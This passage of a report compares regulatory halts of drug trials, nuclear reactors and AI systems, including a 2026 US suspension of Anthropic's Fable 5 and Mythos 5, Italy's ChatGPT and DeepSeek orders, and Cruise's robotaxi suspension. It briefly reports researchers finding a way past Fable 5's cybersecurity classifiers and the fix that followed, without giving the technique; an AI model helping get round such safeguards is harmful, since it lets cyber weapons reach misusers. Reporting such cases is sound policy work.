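A Russian investor bought the rights, and TheraMAB renamed the antibody TAB08, developed a laboratory test on human cells, and used much smaller doses. The limbic puts the new dose at 0.1 percent of the London dose, while Fox News' *Drug that caused elephant man side effect makes comeback after 2006 disaster* puts it at 10 to 20 times less. The 0.1 percent figure is probably the starting dose, and the other figure the upper end of the range. TAB08 passed its first safety trial without serious side effects in 2013 and was in trials for rheumatoid arthritis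 by 2015, according to BioCentury's *CD28 superagonist TGN1412 returns to the clinic as TAB08* (2015).

Sources disagree over whether this was the same product. BioCentury and the limbic describe it as the same antibody under a new name, while *In or out of control*, a scientific review, says that the developers engineered it further. If the molecule was unchanged, the London trial failed because of the dose and the evidence behind it, and the antibody itself could still have been useful.

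### What has ended when a trial ends

Halting a trial can end a product, the company that owned it, or a line of research, and the cases above involved different combinations of these outcomes.

| Case | Product | Company | Line of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDX184 | Ended in 2013 | Continued with other drugs | Continued, and a similar type of drug won approval that year |
| Geron's stem cells | Stopped in 2011, tested again under a new owner | Continued with cancer drugs | Continued |
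| JCAR015 | Ended in 2017 | Continued | Continued through an approved successor |
| Magrolimab | Ended for blood cancers in 2024 | Continued | Weakened by three failed trials |
| RGX-121 | Still on hold in August 2026 | Continued | Continued in other gene therapies |
| TGN1412 | Stopped in 2006, tested again by 2013 | Became insolvent in 2006 | Continued, including other drugs with the same target |

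These cases are well documented, so they probably overstate how often a drug returns to development after a hold. A small company that quietly drops its only drug attracts less attention than one whose drug returns.

Whether a company survives is a surprisingly poor guide to whether its drug will return to development. TeGenero's antibody returned after the company failed. Idenix's two drugs never did, even though the company had plenty of cash. A new owner may be able to buy the rights to a drug cheaply, and rights can also return to an earlier owner. Idenix had licensed an HIV drug to another company, which gave up its rights in March 2012, about a year after the FDA put the drug on hold.

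A drug is easier to revive than a reactor because most of a drug's value lies in information. A new owner needs the formula or the cell line, the safety data and the right to use them, all of which cost little to store. A reactor is expensive to hold and ages while idle. A halted AI model is closer to the drug in this respect because its developer can store a copy cheaply. But patents still run down during a halt, and people who know why an experiment failed find other jobs. Geron's decision to keep some staff for a handover was therefore worth more than storing frozen cells for the same months.

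Even when a line of research survives a hold, some patients who were waiting for the original product do not benefit. The loss of IDX184 probably harmed hepatitis C patients little, because they soon had sofosbuvir, a nucleotide inhibitor approved in 2013. Competition from sofosbuvir would have reduced IDX184's earnings even if the FDA had lifted the hold. Geron's programme later resumed under a new owner, but someone with a recent spinal cord injury in 2011 could not wait that long, so for that person the halt was permanent.

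The number of permanent halts depends on whether one counts trials or molecules. The TGN1412 trial ended in 2006, but development of the molecule was delayed by about seven years.

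## How often halted reactors and trials come back

Most halted reactors and trials resume. In the United States, about four in five reactors that had a long safety shutdown ran again, and the FDA lifted about the same share of publicly announced holds on cell and gene therapy trials. Both figures come from small, incomplete lists. The averages are also a poor guide to any single case, because the chance of resuming varies widely with the age of the plant, the reason for the halt and the decade.

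### Reactor outages that ended in a restart

Lochbaum (2006), in *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, counted 51 outages of a year or more at 41 of the 130 reactors that the United States had licensed. Four followed serious damage, such as a fire, and 11 were to replace or repair a major part. He calls the other 36 "safety restoration" outages, meaning that the owner had to fix dozens or even hundreds of faults that had built up over time.

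Those 36 are the closest to regulatory halts, although the NRC did not order all of them. Half lasted 2.3 years or less, and all but four ended within 3.3 years.

Lochbaum estimated that the 51 outages cost nearly $82 billion in lost revenue (in 2005 dollars) over about 135 reactor-years, or roughly $50 million a month for each idle reactor. Cooper, using Lochbaum's figures, gives an average "cost" of more than $1.5 billion per outage. Lost revenue differs from the owner's loss because it leaves out the cost of repairs and the fuel saved while the reactor is idle.

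Lochbaum's list cannot be used to estimate how often halted reactors restart, because he looked for outages that had ended in a restart. The one exception was Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama, which had been shut for 21 years when he wrote. It restarted in 2007, so the return rate on his list is 100 percent.

Lochbaum, like Cooper, is a critic of the nuclear industry. His employer, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2006), introduced his report by comparing the NRC's record to the film *Groundhog Day*. His views matter little for the outage dates, which are easy to check, but they may affect how he labels the outages. An owner might describe what Lochbaum calls safety restoration as a backlog of maintenance.

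### The reactors missing from the list

The missing reactors are those that stopped over a safety or licensing problem and never ran again. The NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors Undergoing Decommissioning and Permanently Shut Down* and an earlier edition, *U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors Permanently Shut Down* (2010), give closure dates but no reasons, so deciding which closures began as safety halts takes judgement. Nine reactors fit reasonably well up to 2006, when Lochbaum's list ends.

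| Reactor | Stopped | Age in years | Main obstacle to a restart | Given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Point 1 | October 1974 | 12 | Emergency cooling below the required standard | By 1980 |
| Humboldt Bay 3 | July 1976 | 13 | Protection against earthquakes | June 1983 |
| Dresden 1 | October 1978 | 18 | New federal safety rules | About 1984 |
| Yankee Rowe | October 1991 | 30 | Doubts about the reactor vessel | February 1992 |
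| Millstone 1 | November 1995 | 25 | Breaches of the licence | July 1998 |
| Connecticut Yankee | July 1996 | 28 | Doubts about safety systems | December 1996 |
| Zion 2 | September 1996 | 22 | Poor operating standards | January 1998 |
| Maine Yankee | December 1996 | 24 | Cabling and other defects | August 1997 |
| Zion 1 | February 1997 | 23 | Poor operating standards | January 1998 |

Humboldt Bay 3, a 65-megawatt reactor in northern California, stayed halted for seven years before its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), gave up on restarting it. The reactor stopped for refuelling in July 1976, and an NRC order from that May required PG&E to strengthen the plant's safety equipment against earthquakes before resuming operation. By December 1980 PG&E could see that the upgrades would make a restart uneconomical, but it did not announce the reactor's retirement until June 1983, according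 to the NRC's *Humboldt Bay*. In about 1982, while the reactor was still barred from running, a petitioner asked the NRC to make PG&E decommission the plant. The NRC refused because the idle reactor did not endanger the public.

Commonwealth Edison took its Dresden 1 reactor in Illinois off line in October 1978 to install equipment required by new federal rules and clean radioactive deposits from the pipes. The Three Mile Island accident five months later led to more rules. *Dresden*, an archived account of the unit, puts the cost of complying at more than $300 million, which the company thought too much for such an old, small reactor.

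PG&E also faced new requirements after the Three Mile Island accident, while its reactor was idle. Owners of working reactors had to meet them too, but they could earn money from their reactors in the meantime. A long halt therefore adds to the owner's risk, because regulators may impose more restart conditions before it has met the original ones.

### A rough return rate

Adding these nine reactors to Lochbaum's 36 outages gives 45 safety halts, of which nine, or 20 percent, were permanent. This rough tally is original to this report and depends on several choices.

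The 20 percent figure is too high for safety halts in general, mainly because Lochbaum counted only outages of at least a year. That leaves out reactors that stopped over safety and restarted within a year, but the nine permanent halts include four reactors whose owners decided to retire them within a year (Yankee Rowe, Connecticut Yankee, Maine Yankee and Zion 1). Counting only reactors that were still halted after a year, with no decision to retire them, leaves 36 returns and five permanent halts, or 12 percent.

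Four doubtful cases could also go in:

- Trojan in Oregon stopped because of a leaking tube, and its owner already planned to close it.
- Fort St. Vrain in Colorado stopped in 1989 with equipment faults, also shortly before a planned closure.
- Three Mile Island 2 melted down in 1979, so a restart was never realistic.
- Fermi 1 in Michigan closed in 1972 after it failed to get its licence extended.

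Including all four raises the permanent share to 13 of 49, or 27 percent. But damage or faulty parts stopped the first three, so a fairer count also includes Lochbaum's damage and repair outages. The permanent share is then 13 of 64, again 20 percent. The tally leaves out small demonstration reactors from the 1960s, as well as San Onofre 2 and 3 and Crystal River 3, which stopped after 2006.

The average also hides large differences between periods.

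| When the halt began | Returned | Never returned | Permanent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 to 1978 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 1979 to 1994 | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| 1995 to 1997 | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 1998 to 2006 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The first and last rows have too few cases to mean much. The middle two are more useful to compare because the same agency supervised reactors under broadly similar law in both periods. Counting Trojan, Fort St. Vrain and Three Mile Island 2 as permanent safety halts would raise the share for 1979 to 1994 only to 14 percent. By the late 1990s many reactors were older, and some states were opening their electricity markets to competition, so owners had more reason to ask whether an idle plant was worth repairing. The share of permanent halts therefore probably reflects the economics of nuclear power as much as the NRC's strictness.

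### Does a long outage lead to retirement?

Cooper calculates that, of the American reactors that came online, 15 percent retired early, 23 percent had outages of one to three years, and 6 percent had longer ones. Across 122 reactors, he found a correlation of 0.8 between having an outage and retiring early, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect match. This suggests that long outages are a very strong warning sign of early retirement.

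The correlation is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether a reactor that retired during an outage counts in both variables. Cooper's table of risk factors appears to mark Crystal River 3 and San Onofre as both retired and in a long outage. If the correlation also counts them in both variables, part of it follows from the definitions, since every reactor that never restarts has both an outage and a retirement.

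Cooper's percentages also limit how high the correlation could be. Excluding "turnkey" reactors, which manufacturers sold at a fixed price, about 17 percent of reactors retired early and about a third had long outages. If the analysis scored each reactor yes or no on both questions, the correlation could not exceed about 0.65, even if every reactor that retired early had also had a long outage. The correlation he reports is higher, so he must have defined outages differently for this calculation. He may have measured their length, in which case a reactor that never restarted could have counted as having a very long outage.

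Lochbaum's list allows a cleaner test, because all 41 of its reactors restarted at least once. By July 2013, when Cooper wrote, six of them had retired early: Fermi 1, Fort St. Vrain, Rancho Seco, San Onofre 1, Maine Yankee and Crystal River 3. That is 15 percent, the same as Cooper's figure for all completed reactors. Reactors that restart after a long outage therefore seem about as likely to retire early as completed reactors in general. Most of the 0.8 probably comes from reactors that retired during their last outage.

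Cooper's other findings are less open to this objection. Small reactors and those with early construction permits were more likely to retire, though these correlations were much weaker, at just under 0.3. He also concludes that owners most often reconsider a reactor because of safety and close it because of economics, as at Yankee Rowe.

Some reactors also closed permanently soon after restarting. Maine Yankee returned from a year of steam generator repairs in January 1996 and shut down for good that December. Rancho Seco in California restarted in April 1988 after a 2.3-year shutdown, and local voters closed it 14 months later. Lochbaum's list includes both as successful returns, although their owners had little time to earn back what they had spent.

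### Trials held before they begin

The FDA can place a hold on a trial before any patient has taken the drug or while the trial is running. The share of trials that resume should be calculated separately for each kind of hold, because a sponsor whose trial has not begun may only have to improve its application, while one whose trial is running may have to explain an injury or death.

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first applications to test a drug in people. It put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold during the initial 30-day review. It lifted 64 of those holds within a year, after a median of 111 days. Including the applications it never held, more than 95 percent of the 1,410 could go ahead within a year.

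Sponsors had withdrawn some of the other 61 applications, but others were still on hold and may have succeeded later. The 51 percent that came back is therefore a minimum.

Many of these holds concerned missing evidence. Problems with the quality of the drug, or with the documents describing it, contributed to 60 of the 125 holds. The FDA objected to the clinical plans in 67 cases. In 62 of those, it wanted better safeguards, such as clear rules for when a patient should stop taking the drug, but had not seen harm in people. Sponsors could often meet such conditions by supplying documents or changing the plan. Nearly half had not done so within a year, which suggests that even fairly ordinary conditions can be too much for some sponsors, though a few also faced worrying results from animal tests.

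Within a year, 19 of 25 drugs for rare diseases had come off hold, compared with 45 of 100 drugs for other conditions. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The reason is unclear, but sponsors of rare-disease drugs may be more committed to a single product, or the FDA may be more willing to help them when patients have few alternatives.

### Publicly announced holds

Evidence about trials already under way comes mainly from company announcements. Of 33 holds on cell and gene therapies announced from January 2020 to December 2022, the FDA had lifted about 80 percent by the time the count ended, after an average of 6.2 months. That average covers only the lifted holds, so it will rise if the FDA lifts some of the others. The most common trigger was an injury or death, and the FDA most often asked for a change to the trial's protocol.

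CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) reports a separate analysis by Harish Venkatesh and Eunkoo Pacifici of the University of Southern California, who found 94 holds across all types of drug between January 2020 and January 2024. These holds also lasted 6.2 months on average. However, the two analyses cover overlapping periods and probably count some of the same holds, so the matching averages are weaker confirmation than they seem.

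Public announcements also miss most holds. In the 2022 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre had 259 full and 121 partial holds, according to Pink Sheet. Only publicly traded companies have to disclose a hold, and even they may not do so if the drug is a small part of their business. The return rate therefore probably looks higher than it is.

*Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed breakdown for cancer drugs, based on a search of press releases and investor calls by US companies from 2016 to 2021.

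| Reason for the hold | Total | Lifted | Drug or trial ended | Still on hold | Median wait, if lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to patients | 29 | 18 | 6 | 5 | 74 days |
| Manufacturing | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 108 days |
| Other | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Not given |
| All | 39 | 27 | 6 | 6 | Not given |

Excluding unfinished cases, sponsors resumed trials after 27 of 33 holds, or 82 percent. That is close to the figure for cell and gene therapies, and 13 of the 39 total holds were on cell therapies.

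Manufacturing holds took longer to resolve than holds over harm to patients, but every one ended in a return. A company can usually retest a batch of drugs or change how it makes them, then show that the problem is gone. Showing that a drug will not hurt the next patient is harder. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the length of a halt matters less when the owner knows what would end it.

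A drug can still fail after its hold is lifted. The first hold on JCAR015 lasted only five days, but Juno gave up the drug after a second. But of 40 cancer approvals in 2020 and 2021 for drugs developed by small companies, nine were for drugs that had been on hold. Snyder and her colleagues conclude that holds do not necessarily make approval less likely. They worked for drug, diagnostics and investment companies, but they point out a bias in their method, which could find only companies that still existed. Holds imposed because of harm cut the market value of small and medium-sized companies by a median of 15 percent and had no such effect on large ones, so the companies missing from the count may be those that a hold hurt most.

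### What the returns have in common

The reactors that returned to service were mostly younger than those that did not. The median age at the start of the outage was about 12 years for the 36 safety outages that ended in a restart and 23 years for the nine permanent halts. Only two of the 36 involved reactors aged 22 or older, Donald C. Cook 1 in Michigan and Davis-Besse in Ohio, compared with six of the nine permanent halts. The other three permanent halts involved younger reactors, but each produced less than 300 megawatts, which is smaller than any reactor that returned. With only 45 cases and a 22-year cutoff that was chosen after the fact, this pattern may not predict the next case. It does agree with the crossover formula, in which remaining life has a large effect.

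The Millstone plant in Connecticut allows a closer comparison, because one owner had to satisfy the NRC about three reactors at once. Unit 3, the youngest and largest, restarted in July 1998 after 2.3 years offline. Unit 2 restarted in May 1999 after 3.2 years. The owner retired Unit 1, the oldest and smallest, also in July 1998. The company and the regulator were the same in each case, so the outcomes probably differed because of how much each reactor could still earn and how much work it needed.

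Only four of the 36 outages lasted longer than 3.3 years, and outages that long seem to require an unusual owner or a young plant. Three of the four were at Browns Ferry, which is owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that sets its own electricity rates and has no shareholders. In March 1985, TVA shut down or kept shut all three reactors. It restarted Unit 2 in 1991 and Unit 3 in 1995.

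Browns Ferry 1 restarted in May 2007, after 22 years. TVA left it idle for most of that time, much like a ship in "cold" lay-up, and decided only in 2002 to bring it back, at a cost of about $1.8 billion. Because TVA was running two similar reactors on the same site, it did not have to keep a whole plant open just for Unit 1.

The reactor's original licence would have expired in 2013, but in 2006 the NRC extended it by 20 years, almost exactly replacing the time lost. The restart cost about $8, before interest, for each megawatt-hour of electricity the reactor could produce by 2033. That is somewhat less than repairing Crystal River 3 would have cost per megawatt-hour with an extended licence.

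The other long wait was at Three Mile Island 1 in Pennsylvania. It was off for refuelling when the neighbouring reactor melted down in March 1979, and the NRC ordered it to stay shut. Hearings, lawsuits and repairs to corroded steam generator tubes kept it idle for 6.6 years. But the reactor was less than five years old when it stopped and had about 35 years left on its licence. With that much time left, the hypothetical reactor in the first section could withstand a delay of more than nine years instead of two, not counting interest. Three Mile Island 1 ran for another 34 years, until its owner closed it in 2019 because it was losing money. The owner now wants to restart it under the name Crane.

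A change in a plant's earnings can reverse even a retirement, as happened at Palisades in Michigan. Entergy closed the plant in May 2022 for economic reasons, as its contract to sell power ended. Holtec bought it to dismantle it, but decided to restart it instead, with a federal loan of up to $1.52 billion and $300 million from the state. In August 2025 Palisades became the first American reactor to regain operating status after its owner had certified it as permanently closed. It still needed work before it could produce power, including repairs to its steam generators.

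The closure of Palisades was not a regulatory halt, so it does not count toward the return rate. It still shows how much a restart can depend on v, the monthly gain from operating. Restarting the plant was harder than keeping it open would have been, but public money and rising demand for electricity made the attempt worthwhile. In 2013, Cooper singled out Palisades as one of ten plants facing particularly intense problems. He was right that it was vulnerable, but did not foresee that governments would pay to bring it back.

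Owners can also respond differently to the same halt. In November 2025 a UPS MD-11, an ageing three-engine cargo aircraft, crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, after an engine and the structure holding it separated from the wing during take-off. The US Federal Aviation Administration then barred all MD-11s from flying until their owners had inspected them and corrected any faults. UPS, which had already been planning to replace its MD-11s, reportedly retired them all. FedEx had expected to keep flying its MD-11s for several more years, so it had more to gain from meeting the same safety standard, and it reportedly prepared to return them to service.

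## AI systems that regulators have halted so far

Regulators have halted far fewer AI systems than reactors or clinical trials, and only four cases are well documented. In 2023 Italy blocked the chatbot ChatGPT for four weeks. The same year, California suspended the driverless taxis of Cruise, a General Motors company, and General Motors gave up on them before the suspension was lifted. In January 2025 Italy acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. In June 2026 a US government order took two models from the American AI developer Anthropic out of use, and they came back within a month.

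### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that use it for defence. It offered Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like dangerous cybersecurity work.

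According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and others spent thousands of hours testing these safeguards before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

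At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

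The government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor software flaws, which weaker models already on the market could also find.

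Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it later named the models it had tested, while the government published no evidence. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists also asked the government to lift the order, arguing that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026).

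On 26 June Lutnick sent a letter allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. About 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier in the month. He did not mention Fable 5 in the letter. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, nineteen days after shutting it off.

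### What the return took

Anthropic had to change the safeguards but not the model itself. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new classifier that was trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report and blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, so that dangerous ones would be less likely to get through. In the first section's terms, Fable 5 therefore returned in a slightly reduced form, somewhat like a reactor that restarts at lower power.

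The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic, the only public source for CAISI's view, reports that CAISI's researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, it weakens the case for the original order, because the government's technical experts thought well of the safeguards whose supposed weakness was the reason for the shutdown.

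The company also made commitments about future models:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that push forward abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a wide release.
- It will promptly tell the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
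- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Lutnick gave a shorter list in his letter lifting the controls. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

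Like the NRC's confirmatory action letters, this arrangement is voluntary in form but backed by the threat of an order. It also kept some restrictions in place after the formal halt ended. Neither model still needed a licence, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which other organisations, at home and abroad, could have access to Mythos 5.

All this was quick and probably cheap compared with a reactor repair. Anthropic could train a classifier in days and test it on the technique that had caused the trouble. It could store the models at almost no cost while its staff worked on other products. Anthropic mainly lost revenue and reputation. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, it warned investors that the government could take similar action again, which could seriously harm its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic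 warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### An order without published restart conditions

When the government made the order, it published neither the order nor any restart conditions. Reporters who obtained the letter described it differently. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reports that he cited a risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reports can be right, because that risk was the legal ground for the order, but Lutnick did not identify the technical fault that created it.

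The licence requirement applied "until further notice". The letter explained how to apply for a licence but apparently not what Anthropic would have to show to get one. Officials privately told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. Even after Mythos 5's partial return, Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish what steps the government had required.

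Anthropic was therefore worse off than the sponsor of a halted drug trial, because the FDA must explain a hold to the sponsor in writing. But Anthropic had almost daily access to the officials in charge, which few sponsors have. Its technical staff went to the Commerce Department on 15 June, and its co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. A large company can learn the conditions in meetings like these, which a small developer might not get.

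Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged the department to state publicly what the threat was and what would remove it. After the models had returned, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, made a similar criticism in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, which points out that private negotiations left no guidance for the next company. One of its proposals is that emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. This halt lasted nineteen days, so the rule would not have shortened it, but it would have given Anthropic a date to plan around.

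Nobody tested the order's legality. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains why it was open to challenge. Users of a model like Fable 5 send requests and receive answers over the internet, while the model stays on the company's servers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as something other than an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

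Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The legal question at San Onofre also went unanswered, though in that case the owner gave up, not the government.

### Was the order political?

Many critics thought so. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was still fighting that label in court when Lutnick's letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter, writing that each day proved the department had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other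 companies' models with similar abilities. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were never seriously alarmed by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

The government denied this. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the order was not based on a phone call. He said the order had not needed review by other departments. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which, according to Anthropic, had praised the original safeguards.

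Other evidence suggests that politics doesn't fully explain the order. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also mentions reported requests that the company withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure, since OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at the government's request. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, although its other dispute with Anthropic continued. An administration that mainly wanted to punish the company could have kept them in place much longer, though lifting them quickly doesn't rule out a political motive.

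The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes a sensible middle position for a critic of the administration. It grants that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but argues that secrecy and a record of retaliation leave little reason to trust this one. Published conditions would have helped here too, because outsiders could have checked whether the government applied the same test to everyone. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for reviewing new models, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) found it still unpublished in mid-October.

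### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, halted ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 by ordering OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on that data and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about real people. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

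Twelve days later the Garante published a list of conditions. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet most of them, including a clear privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check at sign-up. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. Some conditions, including a stronger system for verifying age, had later deadlines, so OpenAI could resume before it had met them all.

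The Garante also adjusted one condition to let OpenAI delete false personal data where correcting it was not feasible. European law gives people a right to have such data corrected, but OpenAI could not reliably correct a particular statement inside a trained model. If the Garante had insisted on correction, ChatGPT might have stayed out of Italy for years.

The Garante was still investigating whether OpenAI had broken the law when ChatGPT returned. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches that included training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, and OpenAI contested the fine. Because the Garante allowed the restart before finishing its investigation, the halt lasted four weeks instead of twenty months.

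Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data on 30 January 2025, days after the company's chatbot had become popular around the world. The Garante had asked what personal data DeepSeek collected and where it stored them. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and opened an investigation alongside the order. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

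That order appears to have remained in force a year later. DeepSeek probably had little reason to seek a return, because it gave its chatbot away and would have had to accept European privacy law to serve one country. In the crossover formula, v was close to zero while the cost of proof was not. DeepSeek did meet the demands of another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which investigated it for failing to warn users about false answers and closed the case after the company agreed to give clearer warnings.

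Both Italian orders left the models available in other countries, and Italians could still download DeepSeek's model or use it through another company's service. This was possible because DeepSeek publishes its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An order against an operator halts a model with published weights much less completely than the American order halted Fable 5, which only Anthropic could supply.

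### Cruise: a halted service that its owner retired

Cruise is the closest AI parallel to a halted plant whose owner decided to retire it. General Motors (GM) owned most of the company and had spent more than $10 billion on it since 2016. In August 2023 California let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise was also expanding in other states, and GM had talked of $50 billion in annual revenue from Cruise by 2030.

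On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her. It then misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, saying that the cars were an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The DMV said the company had first shown it video that ended before the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging to officials who might have missed it.

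The suspension had no end date. The DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement, and said it would not approve an application until the department was satisfied. The California Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's separate permit to carry passengers. Cruise therefore needed two approvals to resume its business in San Francisco, just as some Japanese reactor owners needed two to restart their reactors. Two days after the DMV's order, Cruise voluntarily stopped driverless operation in the rest of the country.

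Cruise fixed the immediate fault quickly, recalling 950 cars in November to change the software that had made the taxi pull over. Restoring trust in the company took much longer. Its chief executive resigned that month, and in December it dismissed nine other executives and cut about 900 jobs, nearly a quarter of its staff. Federal safety officials and prosecutors were investigating what it had reported about the crash. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. As with Monju, regulators objected partly to the operator, so fixing the software was not enough.

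In 2024 Cruise began returning to the roads in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston, first with human drivers and then with cars that drove themselves under human supervision. It had not regained its driverless permits in California. In August it agreed to offer rides through Uber from 2025, so it still expected to stay in business. On 10 December GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi service, citing the time and money needed to expand it and the growing competition.

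GM expected the decision to save more than $1 billion a year. At that rate, the thirteen and a half months between the suspension and the announcement cost it at least $1.1 billion. Not all of that was strictly a holding cost, because Cruise would have spent heavily on development even if its taxis had been running. But GM was paying to develop a product that brought in almost no revenue, and it was learning little from customers or from driverless trips on public roads.

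The regulators may have played only a limited part in this. They never refused Cruise a restart, and their suspension applied only in California. Texas and Arizona had much lighter rules, yet Cruise did not resume driverless rides there either. Cruise had also lost a lot of money before the crash. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, another large developer of self-driving cars, though no regulator had halted it. GM might well have made the same decision about Cruise a few years later even without the suspension.

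Still, the halt probably brought the decision forward, partly because a rival kept operating. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept its California permits and was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week by late 2024. The crossover formula treats v, the monthly gain from operating, as fixed, but for Cruise it was falling because each month of delay let Waymo take customers and gather experience that Cruise would have had to match. A reactor owner rarely has this problem, because electricity sells just as well after a long outage as before it.

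GM had another good use for the money and engineers, as Geron did when it dropped its stem cell trial. GM bought out Cruise's other shareholders, cut about half of the remaining staff and moved much of the rest to driver assistance for ordinary cars. In October 2025 it announced a system, planned for 2028, that would let drivers take their eyes off the road. The taxi service ended, but GM kept part of the technology for a product that did not depend on the suspended permits.

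### What four cases can show

| System | Restart conditions | What the owner did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unpublished, settled in private talks | Blocked one technique and made commitments | Fable 5 back after 19 days, Mythos 5 partly back after 14 |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Published after 12 days | Added notices, an age check and ways to object | Back after 4 weeks |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Compliance with European privacy law | Denied that the law applied | Apparently still halted a year later |
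| Cruise | Given to the company, with no time limit | Changed software and managers, then stopped | Retired after 13½ months |

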